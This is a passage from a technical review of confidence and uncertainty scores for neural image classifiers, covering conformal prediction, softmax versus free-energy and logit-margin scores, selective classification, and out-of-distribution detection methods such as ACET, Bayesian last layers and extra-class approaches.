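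The comparison with LAC gives less support to the argument for moving away from softmax. LAC uses only softmax probabilities, but its sets contain 14.79 classes on average, compared with 32.93 for APS with the free energy. Akhavan Attar and colleagues call LAC non-adaptive, but in their results its sets grow from 10.77 classes for the easiest images to about 47 for ranks 11–100. The softmax probabilities already contained a lot of information about rank, which APS used poorly. Adding the free energy to LAC also reduces its average set size, but only from 14.79 classes to 13.89.

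Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, found a simpler way to improve APS, which is to replace its random fraction with a small constant. This consistently gave smaller sets, but APS still did badly in the comparison, which averages set sizes over error levels from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the improved APS averaged 15.5 classes, while a score based on the margin between logits averaged 8.12. The same margin score did consistently worse when computed from probabilities, so there can be a good reason to use logits that is unrelated to the free energy.

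The best score for that network, at 7.64, was a first-order estimate of how far the last hidden representation is from one that would give exactly the right output. For most other combinations of network and dataset, the best score was the distance to the average calibration example of the class. Boman computed these distances from features, logits or probabilities. Such distances can be useful inside a network even if they don't measure how far apart images are.

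### Does the free energy fall as rank rises?

Akhavan Attar and colleagues support their method with a theorem. They write that, for a classifier trained to convergence on representative data, the average negative free energy strictly decreases as the true class's rank increases from 1. In the proof, they first replace the negative free energy with the maximum logit, which is always close to it. If the true class has rank 1, the maximum logit belongs to it, and training pushes that logit up. Otherwise, the maximum logit belongs to a wrong class. The last step relies on calibration, since a well-calibrated classifier is more confident, on average, when it is right.

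This argument compares correct predictions with incorrect ones, so it does not explain why the average should be lower for rank 3 than for rank 2. Calibration is also a property of the probabilities, which do not change when the same constant is added to every logit.

A small example shows that both gaps matter. Suppose there are three classes and two equally common kinds of input. For kind A, the classes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For kind B, they have 0.8, 0.11 and 0.09. A classifier that outputs exactly these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, and if the input reveals nothing more about the class, no classifier has a lower average loss. Choose the logits so that they add up to zero for every input. The negative free energy is then 1.30 for kind A and 1.61 for kind B, which gives the averages in the first row:

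| Average negative free energy | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits add up to zero | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| All logits of kind B lowered by 1 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.98 |

The average rises from rank 2 to rank 3 because inputs whose true class has rank 2 are usually of kind A, which has the lower value, while those whose true class has rank 3 are almost equally likely to be of either kind. In the second row, all three logits of every kind B input are lower by 1. This leaves the probabilities, calibration and loss unchanged, but the correct predictions now have the lowest average.

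The theorem is therefore false as stated, but the pattern it describes can still occur. Akhavan Attar and colleagues found it in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, where the negative free energies shifted downward as the rank increased. They observed this in only one trained network, so it would have to be checked again for another.

### What softmax saturation loses

Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that the saturation of softmax confidence limits how well prediction sets can adapt. The derivative of the confidence p with respect to the largest logit is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

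With two classes, softmax confidence is a strictly increasing function of the logit margin m, and one can recover the margin exactly:

m = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Confidences of 0.9933 and 0.9999997 look almost the same, but they correspond to margins of 5 and 15. Saturation compresses the scale without changing the order. Conformal prediction only uses the order, because applying the same strictly increasing function to every score also moves the threshold and leaves all the sets as they were. Akhavan Attar and colleagues make this point themselves when they describe LAC. Flattening alone therefore cannot make the sets less adaptive. (Rounding can. In 32-bit arithmetic, two-class confidence becomes exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, and all larger margins tie. Using the logits directly avoids this.)

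With more than two classes, the margin alone no longer determines confidence, but the full list of probabilities still determines every difference between logits, since f_i − f_j = log(p_i / p_j). The probabilities omit only the common level of the logits, a single number for each input. The free energy can therefore provide no information beyond the probabilities except this number, which has no effect on the decision boundary.

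Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the two CIFAR-100 images to show that free energy separates an easy image, where the true class has rank 1, from a hard one, where it has rank 27. Softmax confidence also orders them correctly, at 1.0 and 0.998. With 100 classes, a confidence of 0.998 means the hard image has a margin of roughly 6 to 11 in favour of a wrong class. It is a confident error, and its lower free energy score is a useful warning. But adding 100 to every logit would change the scores to 132.49 and 114.08. Their ratio, which determines how differently the method treats the two images, would fall from 2.3 to 1.16.

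### Which score predicts errors best

In selective classification, a network answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold, and a person or another system handles the rest. The score has to rank inputs by how likely the network is to be right. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) recall Chow's rule, a classical result that softmax confidence is the best possible score if the softmax probabilities are the true probabilities. They also trace the use of the logit margin to reject doubtful inputs back to an application from 1990.

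Kalita and Singh compared several scores on four datasets. They took convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Maximum logit | Negative free energy |
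|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.813 | 0.794 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.722 | 0.686 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.767 |
| All four | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.804 | 0.784 |

The margin and softmax confidence performed almost equally well, and both did better than the two scores that depend on the common level of the logits. Kalita and Singh attribute the free energy's poor result to last layers that leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated. That seems plausible, and it is a weakness of the score. The margin also remained useful where softmax looks saturated, separating correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.773 among those with a confidence of at least 0.90.

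The scale of the logits can also cause problems for softmax confidence. Two inputs with logits of (3, 0, −10) and (3.2, 0, 0) have confidences of 0.953 and 0.925, so the first looks safer even though its margin is smaller. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the second more confident, without changing the predicted classes or the order of the margins. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, identify this sensitivity to scale as a serious problem for softmax-based scores. They propose two alternatives based on raw logits, the logit margin and a geometric margin (for a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary). Both were more reliable than the softmax scores on a range of datasets and classifiers, including in tests on data that differed from the training data.

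Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that a different correction worked well. Some accurate networks are surprisingly bad at recognising their own mistakes. One of them, an EfficientNet-V2-XL, never gets below an error rate of 5% however few images it answers, and its error rate even rises when it becomes very selective. The remedy is to subtract the mean from the logits, divide by their size and take the largest entry:

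max_k (f_k − f̄) / ‖f − f̄‖_p,

where f̄ is the mean logit and ‖·‖_p is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the absolute entries. One chooses p on a small labelled sample. With this score, the same network reaches an error rate of 2% while answering 55.3% of the images.

Subtracting the mean removes the common level of the logits, and the division removes their overall size. The score then measures how far the top class stands out relative to the spread of the others. With p = 2, for example, logits of (6, 0, −6) score 0.71 and logits of (3, −1.5, −1.5) score 0.82, although the first margin is larger, 6 compared with 4.5. Cattelan and Silva found that discarding logit magnitude improved error detection in many of these classifiers. After the correction, a network's performance at selective classification depended almost entirely on its accuracy, and the gains persisted when the test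 data differed from the training data.

These studies disagree about which score is best. Kalita and Singh saw no useful difference between margin and confidence, Liang and colleagues prefer raw margins, and Cattelan and Silva normalise the logits. Logit scale probably varies between inputs much more in some networks than in others, which would favour different scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which adds a feature-space distance to confidence, notes that such benchmark results depend on the classifier, and that simple confidence scores are hard to beat once a classifier is well trained. A few hundred labelled images are enough to compare the simple scores on the network in use.

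### Predictions that survive small changes

A more direct way to look for fragile predictions is to alter the image slightly and see whether the predicted class changes. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the class stays the same with how little the confidence changes. It detected errors less well than plain softmax confidence in every family of networks. For the networks in the table above, its AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

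An inequality explains why the extra work adds so little. Let Δ be the change in the logit vector that an alteration of the image causes. If the predicted class flips, then

m(x) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.

The √2 arises for the same reason as in the Lipschitz bound by Tsuzuku and colleagues, but Δ is measured, so the inequality needs no Lipschitz constant. Whether an image's prediction flips depends on its margin and on how its logits move, and the margin is already known from the original prediction. So the test can only help if the logits of misclassified images move differently from those of correctly classified images with the same margin.

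On clean images, the size of Δ hardly predicts errors among images with similar margins. Kalita and Singh sorted the images of each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of Δ predicted errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. In the convolutional networks, the size of Δ was also almost unrelated to the margin, so the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins.

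The distance between an altered image and its original was a poor predictor of the alteration's effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the class of 21.7% of images and extra brightness changed the class of only 2.8%, although the brighter images were about twice as far from the originals in ℓ₂ distance. This fits the earlier finding that the direction of a change matters at least as much as its length.

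The same inequality gives a guarantee that uses only the margin. Each of n unlabelled calibration images gets a score, which is √2 times the largest ‖Δ‖₂ over the six changes. For a chosen level β, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉-th smallest score. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, that is the 951st. A new image gets a certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold, without the six changes being applied to it. By the argument behind conformal prediction, the probability that a new image gets a certificate and still flips under one of the six changes is at most β.

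In the 84 runs with β = 0.05, 23.2% of images got a certificate, and only 0.02% of all images got one and then flipped. The network classified 98.9% of the certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the others. The guarantee is much weaker than these figures because it limits the share of all images that are both certified and flip, rather than the share of certified images that flip. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images got a certificate, so the 5% limit would have held even if all of them had flipped.

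The certificate also covers only the six changes. The boundary may still be very close to a certified image in some other direction, so a margin above the threshold does not certify boundary distance. The threshold is valid only for images like the calibration images. When Kalita and Singh applied a threshold from clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones, at most 0.8% of the corrupted images were certified, though none of those flipped.

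The consistency score can also be worth computing when images are corrupted. Under noise, networks became overconfident, and the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful of the six changes, probably because it removes some of the noise and so exposes predictions that depended on it. But the consistency score's advantage was hard to exploit without labelled examples of similar noise. When Kalita and Singh used only clean images to train a rule combining consistency with confidence, the rule's gain under noise shrank to 0.009.

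## Logit size and unfamiliar inputs

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs often use the maximum logit or the negative free energy as a score. They flag any input that scores below a cut-off set on familiar images, which assumes that familiar inputs have larger logits. But Hein and colleagues proved that the gaps between logits grow without limit along almost every ray leaving the training data, so inputs unlike anything in the training set can have very large gaps. The detectors still work fairly well on photographs, apparently because unfamiliar photographs activate a network's learned features only weakly.

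Strictly, the theorem covers only the gaps between logits, and an earlier example had a ray along which the maximum logit fell to minus infinity. Ordinary training tends to prevent that. For one training input with last hidden representation h, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last-layer weights of class k is (p_k − y_k)h, where p_k is the softmax probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Over all classes, the p_k and the y_k each add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero. Gradient descent on the loss therefore never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors, while weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, found a sum of almost exactly zero in their networks, which started from small weights and used weight decay. If the sum is zero, the logits of every input add up to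 the same constant S, and with K classes and logit margin m(x),

max_k f_k(x) ≥ S/K + ((K − 1)/K) · m(x).

In such a network, the maximum logit must grow whenever the margin does, so the theorem is also a problem for maximum-logit detectors. The free energy stays within a fixed distance of the maximum logit, so detectors that use it have the same problem.

### Confidence on noise and other datasets

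Hein and colleagues tested ordinary networks on images from other datasets and on noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC here is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

| Test images | Average softmax confidence | AUROC |
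|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.872 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 |

The network is too confident about all the unfamiliar images, but in every row except the last it is less confident about them than about familiar ones. For the last row, Hein and colleagues changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the network's confidence as much as possible. The results still looked like noise.

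They also multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers, so the behaviour in the theorem can begin close to the range of real images. When they clipped scaled noise back to valid pixel values, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% in each of four ordinary networks, so limiting pixel values is not enough to keep confidence low. However, clipping noise scaled by 8.1 sets about 88% of its values to the maximum, which makes the images unlike most photographs.

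Many other kinds of data have no such limits. *Know Your Limits* was motivated by hospital records, in which a single measurement may be far outside the range seen in training. The paper proves that as one input coordinate grows without limit, four common measures of uncertainty level off at fixed values: softmax confidence, the entropy of the predicted probabilities and two measures of disagreement among several networks. The proof assumes that every logit depends on every coordinate in the linear region where the input ends up.

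Averaging several networks therefore does not solve the problem. Suppose five networks each become certain of a class as the input moves away from the data. If all five choose the same class, the average confidence tends to 1. If they split three to two, it levels off at 0.6. On a two-dimensional toy problem, most of the methods tested had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. The effect was weaker in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

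### Detectors based on the maximum logit and free energy

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* argues for the maximum logit because softmax confidence can be low on familiar images when a network has many similar classes. The network may recognise a dog but split the probability between two breeds. Suppose the logits are 20 for both breeds and 0 for eight other classes. The confidence is then 0.5, whereas an unfamiliar image with one logit of 8 and nine of 0 has a confidence of 0.997. Softmax confidence therefore ranks the unfamiliar image above the dog, and the maximum logit reverses that order. The dog image is exactly on the decision boundary between the breeds, so a detector that correctly classifies it as familiar cannot be measuring distance to the boundary.

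The paper compared the two scores in ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet and for Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Places365 | Computer-generated blobs | 0.72 | 0.98 |
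| Places365 | Textures | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | Scenes from other classes | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The improvement was largest for blobs and textures. Both scores were only moderately better than guessing on new kinds of scene, which are arguably the most realistic test of the Places365 network. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, the two scores were almost equal, with average AUROCs of 0.901 and 0.902.

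Liu and colleagues tested the free energy on a CIFAR-10 network with six sets of unfamiliar images. A cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar ones with softmax confidence and 33.0% with the free energy. The free energy ranked images only slightly better overall, raising the average AUROC from 0.909 to 0.919, and it lowered the AUROC for textures and house numbers.

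Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They treat exp(−F(x)), once normalised, as the probability density of the inputs, so that a large negative free energy would mean a common kind of input. But the training loss doesn't determine this density, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged. And if the maximum logit grows in proportion to distance along most rays, the integral of exp(−F(x)) over the whole input space is infinite, so it can't be normalised. Restricting the inputs to valid images makes the integral finite, but the loss still doesn't determine the density.

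Liu and colleagues also argue that training raises the negative free energy of familiar inputs. If a small training step could change the logits of one input directly, the negative free energy would change in proportion to

p_y − Σ_k p_k²,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, this is 0.08 when p_y is 0.9, but −0.72 when p_y is 0.1. So the step raises the score if the network is already right and lowers it if the network is confidently wrong. This supports their claim for most training images, but it says nothing about unfamiliar ones.

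Their second method avoids this gap by including the free energy in the loss. It fine-tunes the network on familiar images and a large collection of other images, penalizing familiar images whose negative free energy is too low and other images whose negative free energy is too high. This lowered the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give uniform probabilities on the same kind of extra images.

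### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that these detectors work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden representation, whose entries respond to learned patterns such as fur or wheels. An object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer entries are large and the logits are smaller.

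Dietterich and Guyer review earlier studies that found the last hidden representation has a smaller norm for images from classes absent from training. They looked at the individual entries of this representation in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those six classes had about ten entries above 1 on average, while images from the other four had about six.

To find out which features matter, researchers blurred the main object in photographs but left the background sharp. If a feature responded less after blurring, they counted it as detecting something present in the object. They then compared images from seven new classes with the average for familiar ones. For the image with the smallest maximum logit, features that detect something present and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 units of the shortfall from that average. The three other types of feature combined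 accounted for 1.3. Across all 857 images from new classes, the first type accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis predicts that the maximum logit should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden representation is from the nearest class average while allowing for how much the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance uses all the features for every class, whereas each logit emphasises those relevant to its own class. The AUROCs agree with this:

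| Images | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 familiar and 4 new classes | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 familiar and 10 new classes | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 familiar and 4 new classes | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

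Two other predictions held. Training on 80 extra classes, which should produce a richer set of features, raised the maximum logit's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.757 to 0.886. In the blurring experiment, which removed features from familiar objects without making the objects new, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. A low maximum logit can therefore mean that a familiar object is hard to see.

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found similar signs of weak activation in a network for handwritten digits. Noise and images from other datasets had lower logits on average than correctly classified digits. But softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.241 for detecting one kind of noise, so the noise usually got higher confidence than the digits. A small network that used all ten logits separated this noise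 from the digits perfectly, although its training set included examples of the same noise.

The average of the ten logits was lower for the unfamiliar images, so it gave some information about whether an image was familiar. That is possible because Aigrain and Detyniecki trained with RMSprop, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the argument that the classes' weight vectors keep a constant sum does not apply.

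### Outputs that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for many realistic changes, outputs tended to approach a constant as inputs became less like the training data, whereas the theorem suggests that they become more extreme. The constant was usually close to the best single prediction that can be made without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, or 10% for each of ten equally common classes.

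They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks, transformers and three different losses. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small separate model to distinguish each test set from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main networks' outputs tended to be to the constant. Networks trained to predict a number and its uncertainty gave larger uncertainties for less familiar inputs, closer to that of the best constant prediction, so the effect was not just a shrinking of the outputs.

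Kang and colleagues attribute this to the network's later layers, where the representations of familiar inputs mostly lie in the few directions that the weight matrix amplifies. The representations of unfamiliar inputs lie more outside these directions, so multiplying by the weights shrinks them. This shrinking builds up over several layers until the biases dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the best constant prediction.

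They also prove a version of this for idealised deep ReLU networks. Gradient flow leads such networks towards solutions with small weights and a large enough margin, as described in the section on training. If the network is deep and wide enough, each weight matrix then passes on little more than the component of its input in a single direction. An input whose representation has almost no component in that direction at some layer gets a small output. The theorem does not show that unfamiliar inputs must have such representations, so that step depends on the experiments.

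### How the theorem and the detectors fit together

The two results concern different properties of the input. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles its logits, so

f(x) = ‖x‖ · f(x/‖x‖).

The first factor is the length of the input, and the second depends only on its direction. Kang and colleagues consider inputs of length at most 1 and find that the second factor can be small for unfamiliar directions. Hein and colleagues keep the direction fixed and let the length grow without limit, so the logit gap eventually becomes large even if the second factor is very small, as long as it is not zero. Biases change the gap by at most a fixed amount, as shown earlier.

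If a classifier has logits f₁ = x₁ + 0.02x₂ and f₂ = 0, and the familiar inputs of class 1 lie near (10, 0), those inputs have a margin of about 10. An unfamiliar input at (0, 10) has the same length but a margin of only 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55. In that direction, the margin reaches 10 only at a length of 500. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so its length is at most about 55. An input of that length in the x₂ direction would have a margin of 1.1 and a confidence of 0.75.

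The unfamiliar input in this example is close to the decision boundary, but unfamiliar inputs need not be. As in the tent network, the margin can stay small at any distance from the boundary. Weak activation therefore explains why a small logit may indicate an unfamiliar input, but it doesn't determine how much the input would have to change to alter its class.

### Where weak activation is not a reliable sign

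An input optimised for confidence can be unfamiliar to people and still activate familiar features strongly. In the linear example, moving from (0, 10) to (5, 10) raises the margin from 0.2 to 5.2. This shows how such inputs are possible, but it doesn't explain why a trained network can assign high confidence to optimised noise that still looks like noise. Kang and colleagues list adversarial inputs as an exception to the drift of predictions towards a constant. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) already noted that a cut-off on softmax probability did not solve the problem of fooling images.

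Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed a prediction by Dietterich and Guyer that the maximum logit is easy to raise. They used a network that knew 20 classes and treated 180 others as new. On unaltered images, the maximum logit separated familiar classes from new ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Altering only the images from new classes reduced the AUROC to 0.01. When they altered all the images in the same way, the logits of familiar images rose too, and the ranking mostly stayed the same.

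Attacks on familiar images do not have a consistent effect on logit size either. Kalita and Singh found larger negative free energies after attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, while Aigrain and Detyniecki found that the maximum logit in their digit network averaged 3.4 after DeepFool, compared with 16.5 for correctly classified digits. Part of the difference arises because DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes, whereas other attacks continue and increase the network's confidence in the wrong class.

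New classes that resemble familiar ones are a more common problem. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where the network mistakes such classes for familiar ones with high confidence. When an image contains both a familiar and a new object, the familiar one can produce a large logit by itself. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that detectors which rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that the network's features do not capture. The familiarity hypothesis can account for all these failures, since the familiar features are still present in each case.

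The effect of noise is harder to explain. Kang and colleagues found that adding noise to CIFAR-10 images moved the outputs towards the constant, but the network that Hein and colleagues tested assigned higher confidence to pure noise than to photographs from other datasets. The two studies used different networks and different kinds of noise, and no theory yet predicts which outcome will occur. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs.

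These limits have shaped newer detectors, but the simple scores remain in use. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* still calls the maximum logit a strong baseline for recognising and segmenting images. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in the last layer discard features that don't help tell the known classes apart but do help spot new ones. Their method uses the features from before and after this weighting, and significantly outperformed earlier methods across several architectures. This suggests that the logits omit useful information about unfamiliar inputs, even when they detect such inputs fairly well.

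Average scores can also hide large differences. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) notes that many detectors get worse when moved to another architecture. *GHOST*, which normalises logits to reduce the influence of feature size, gives evidence that performance can vary greatly between classes of the same network. A cut-off on the maximum logit therefore needs testing on the network in use, and preferably for each class.

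### Radial basis functions: low confidence far from the data

The most direct remedy is to make the logits depend on distance from the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network does this with

f_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the x_l are the N training inputs, the a_kl are learned weights and γ > 0 sets how quickly the influence of a training input fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value of Σ_l |a_il − a_jl| over all pairs of classes i and j. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

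r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) ).

The result follows because each exponential in the sum is at most exp(−γr²), so the gap between any two logits is at most A·exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this bound at most log(1 + Kε), which keeps the softmax probabilities within ε of uniform. For ten classes, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and A = 1,000, the required distance is 3.04. With A = 1,000,000, it is only 4.02.

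Such a network can reverse the relation between logits and boundary distance. Let f₁ = 10·exp(−(x − 1)²) and f₂ = 10·exp(−(x + 1)²), with one training input per class at 1 and −1, so the decision boundary is at 0. At x = 1 the margin is 9.8 and the boundary is 1 away. At x = 4 the margin is 0.001 and the boundary is 4 away. The small margin at x = 4 is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs but misleading as a measure of boundary distance.

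The theorem measures distance in input space, which is a poor guide to whether two photographs show similar things. Hein and colleagues say that obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks is an important open problem.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Their practical proposal is to train ordinary networks for low confidence on noise. In the simpler version, CEDA, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises the highest class probability on them. The other version, ACET, first searches within 0.3 of each noise image for the point with the highest confidence, then trains on that point, much as adversarial training does. For CIFAR-10, the average confidence changed as follows:

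| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET did not increase test error. It solves the problem for optimised noise of the type used in training and helps a lot with house numbers, but it does not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. It also offers no guarantee far from the training data, because the network is still a ReLU network. The median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

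Kang and colleagues suggest changing the task so that drifting towards a constant prediction becomes useful. They trained a network to predict the reward for each decision: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction gives not answering the highest reward. The network declined to answer more often as the images became less familiar, but this again depends on its predictions drifting towards that constant.

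### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proposed this in 2020 for ReLU networks. With two classes, let μ be the average gap between the logits over the plausible weights, and v its variance. A standard approximation to the probability of the first class is

σ( μ / √(1 + πv/8) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

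Far along a ray, μ grows in proportion to the scaling factor α and v in proportion to α², so their effects balance and the probability approaches a limit below 1. This limit can still be high. It is 0.96 if μ = 2α and v = α², and 0.83 if μ = 2α and v = 4α². Rashid and colleagues point out that this approach does not guarantee the ideal confidence on far-away inputs.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* presents a method that makes the variance grow faster, in proportion to α³, so the fraction inside σ tends to zero and the confidence tends to 0.5. Rashid and colleagues object that the method targets only inputs far from the data and that unfamiliar inputs near the data are an afterthought.

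### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs, with the logit

f_{K+1}(x) = Σ_i u_i · h_i(x)² + b,

where h(x) is the last hidden representation and every u_i is positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to h(x), while the extra one grows with its square and must eventually overtake them. If there is one hidden value h, an ordinary logit of 5h and an extra logit of 0.01h², this happens at h = 500. Up to that point, the network can be extremely confident in the ordinary class.

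They prove that no ordinary class's probability can tend to 1 along a ray, whatever network produces h(x). This result is weak on its own, since a limit of 0.999 would satisfy it. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class has the highest probability in the limit for almost every direction. The proof requires h(x) to grow without limit, so it does not cover directions in which all of a network's hidden units eventually output zero. The theorem by Hein and colleagues has the same rare exception.

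Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images and call the method PreLoad. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that networks for CIFAR-10 wrongly accept when the cut-off accepts 95% of familiar images. The far-away inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000. The realistic benchmark result is an average over six sets of images with values in the ordinary range, and two of those sets are noise.

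| Method | Far-away inputs | Realistic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 100% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the free energy | 100% | 15.6% |
| Gaussian mixture on hidden representations | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

A method that does well on one kind of unfamiliar input can do badly on the other. Free-energy fine-tuning helps with realistic images but fails completely far from the data, while the Gaussian mixture, which measures how typical a hidden representation is, does the reverse. The ordinary extra class does as well as PreLoad on realistic images, so the squared term seems to matter only far from the data. The gain on realistic images probably comes from the extra training images.

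### Distance-aware networks

*Know Your Limits* mentions another possible solution, distance-aware models, which measure distance from the training data inside the network. One of them, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, from 2020), replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty increases as a hidden representation moves away from those of the training data. This can work only if unfamiliar inputs don't get familiar representations, so SNGP also restricts the earlier layers.

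The restriction applies to residual blocks, which add a learned function g(h) to their input h. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c < 1, the block multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. After L such blocks, the factor is between (1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L, so two different inputs cannot get the same representation.

For ten blocks with c = 0.5, the largest possible factor in this range is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times the smallest. With c = 0.1, it is about 7.4 times. A smaller c preserves distances better but restricts what each block can learn. The guarantee does not cover layers that reduce the size of an image, and these can also merge different inputs. Even if a network preserved distances perfectly, its uncertainty would measure an input's distance from the training data, not its distance from the nearest change of class.
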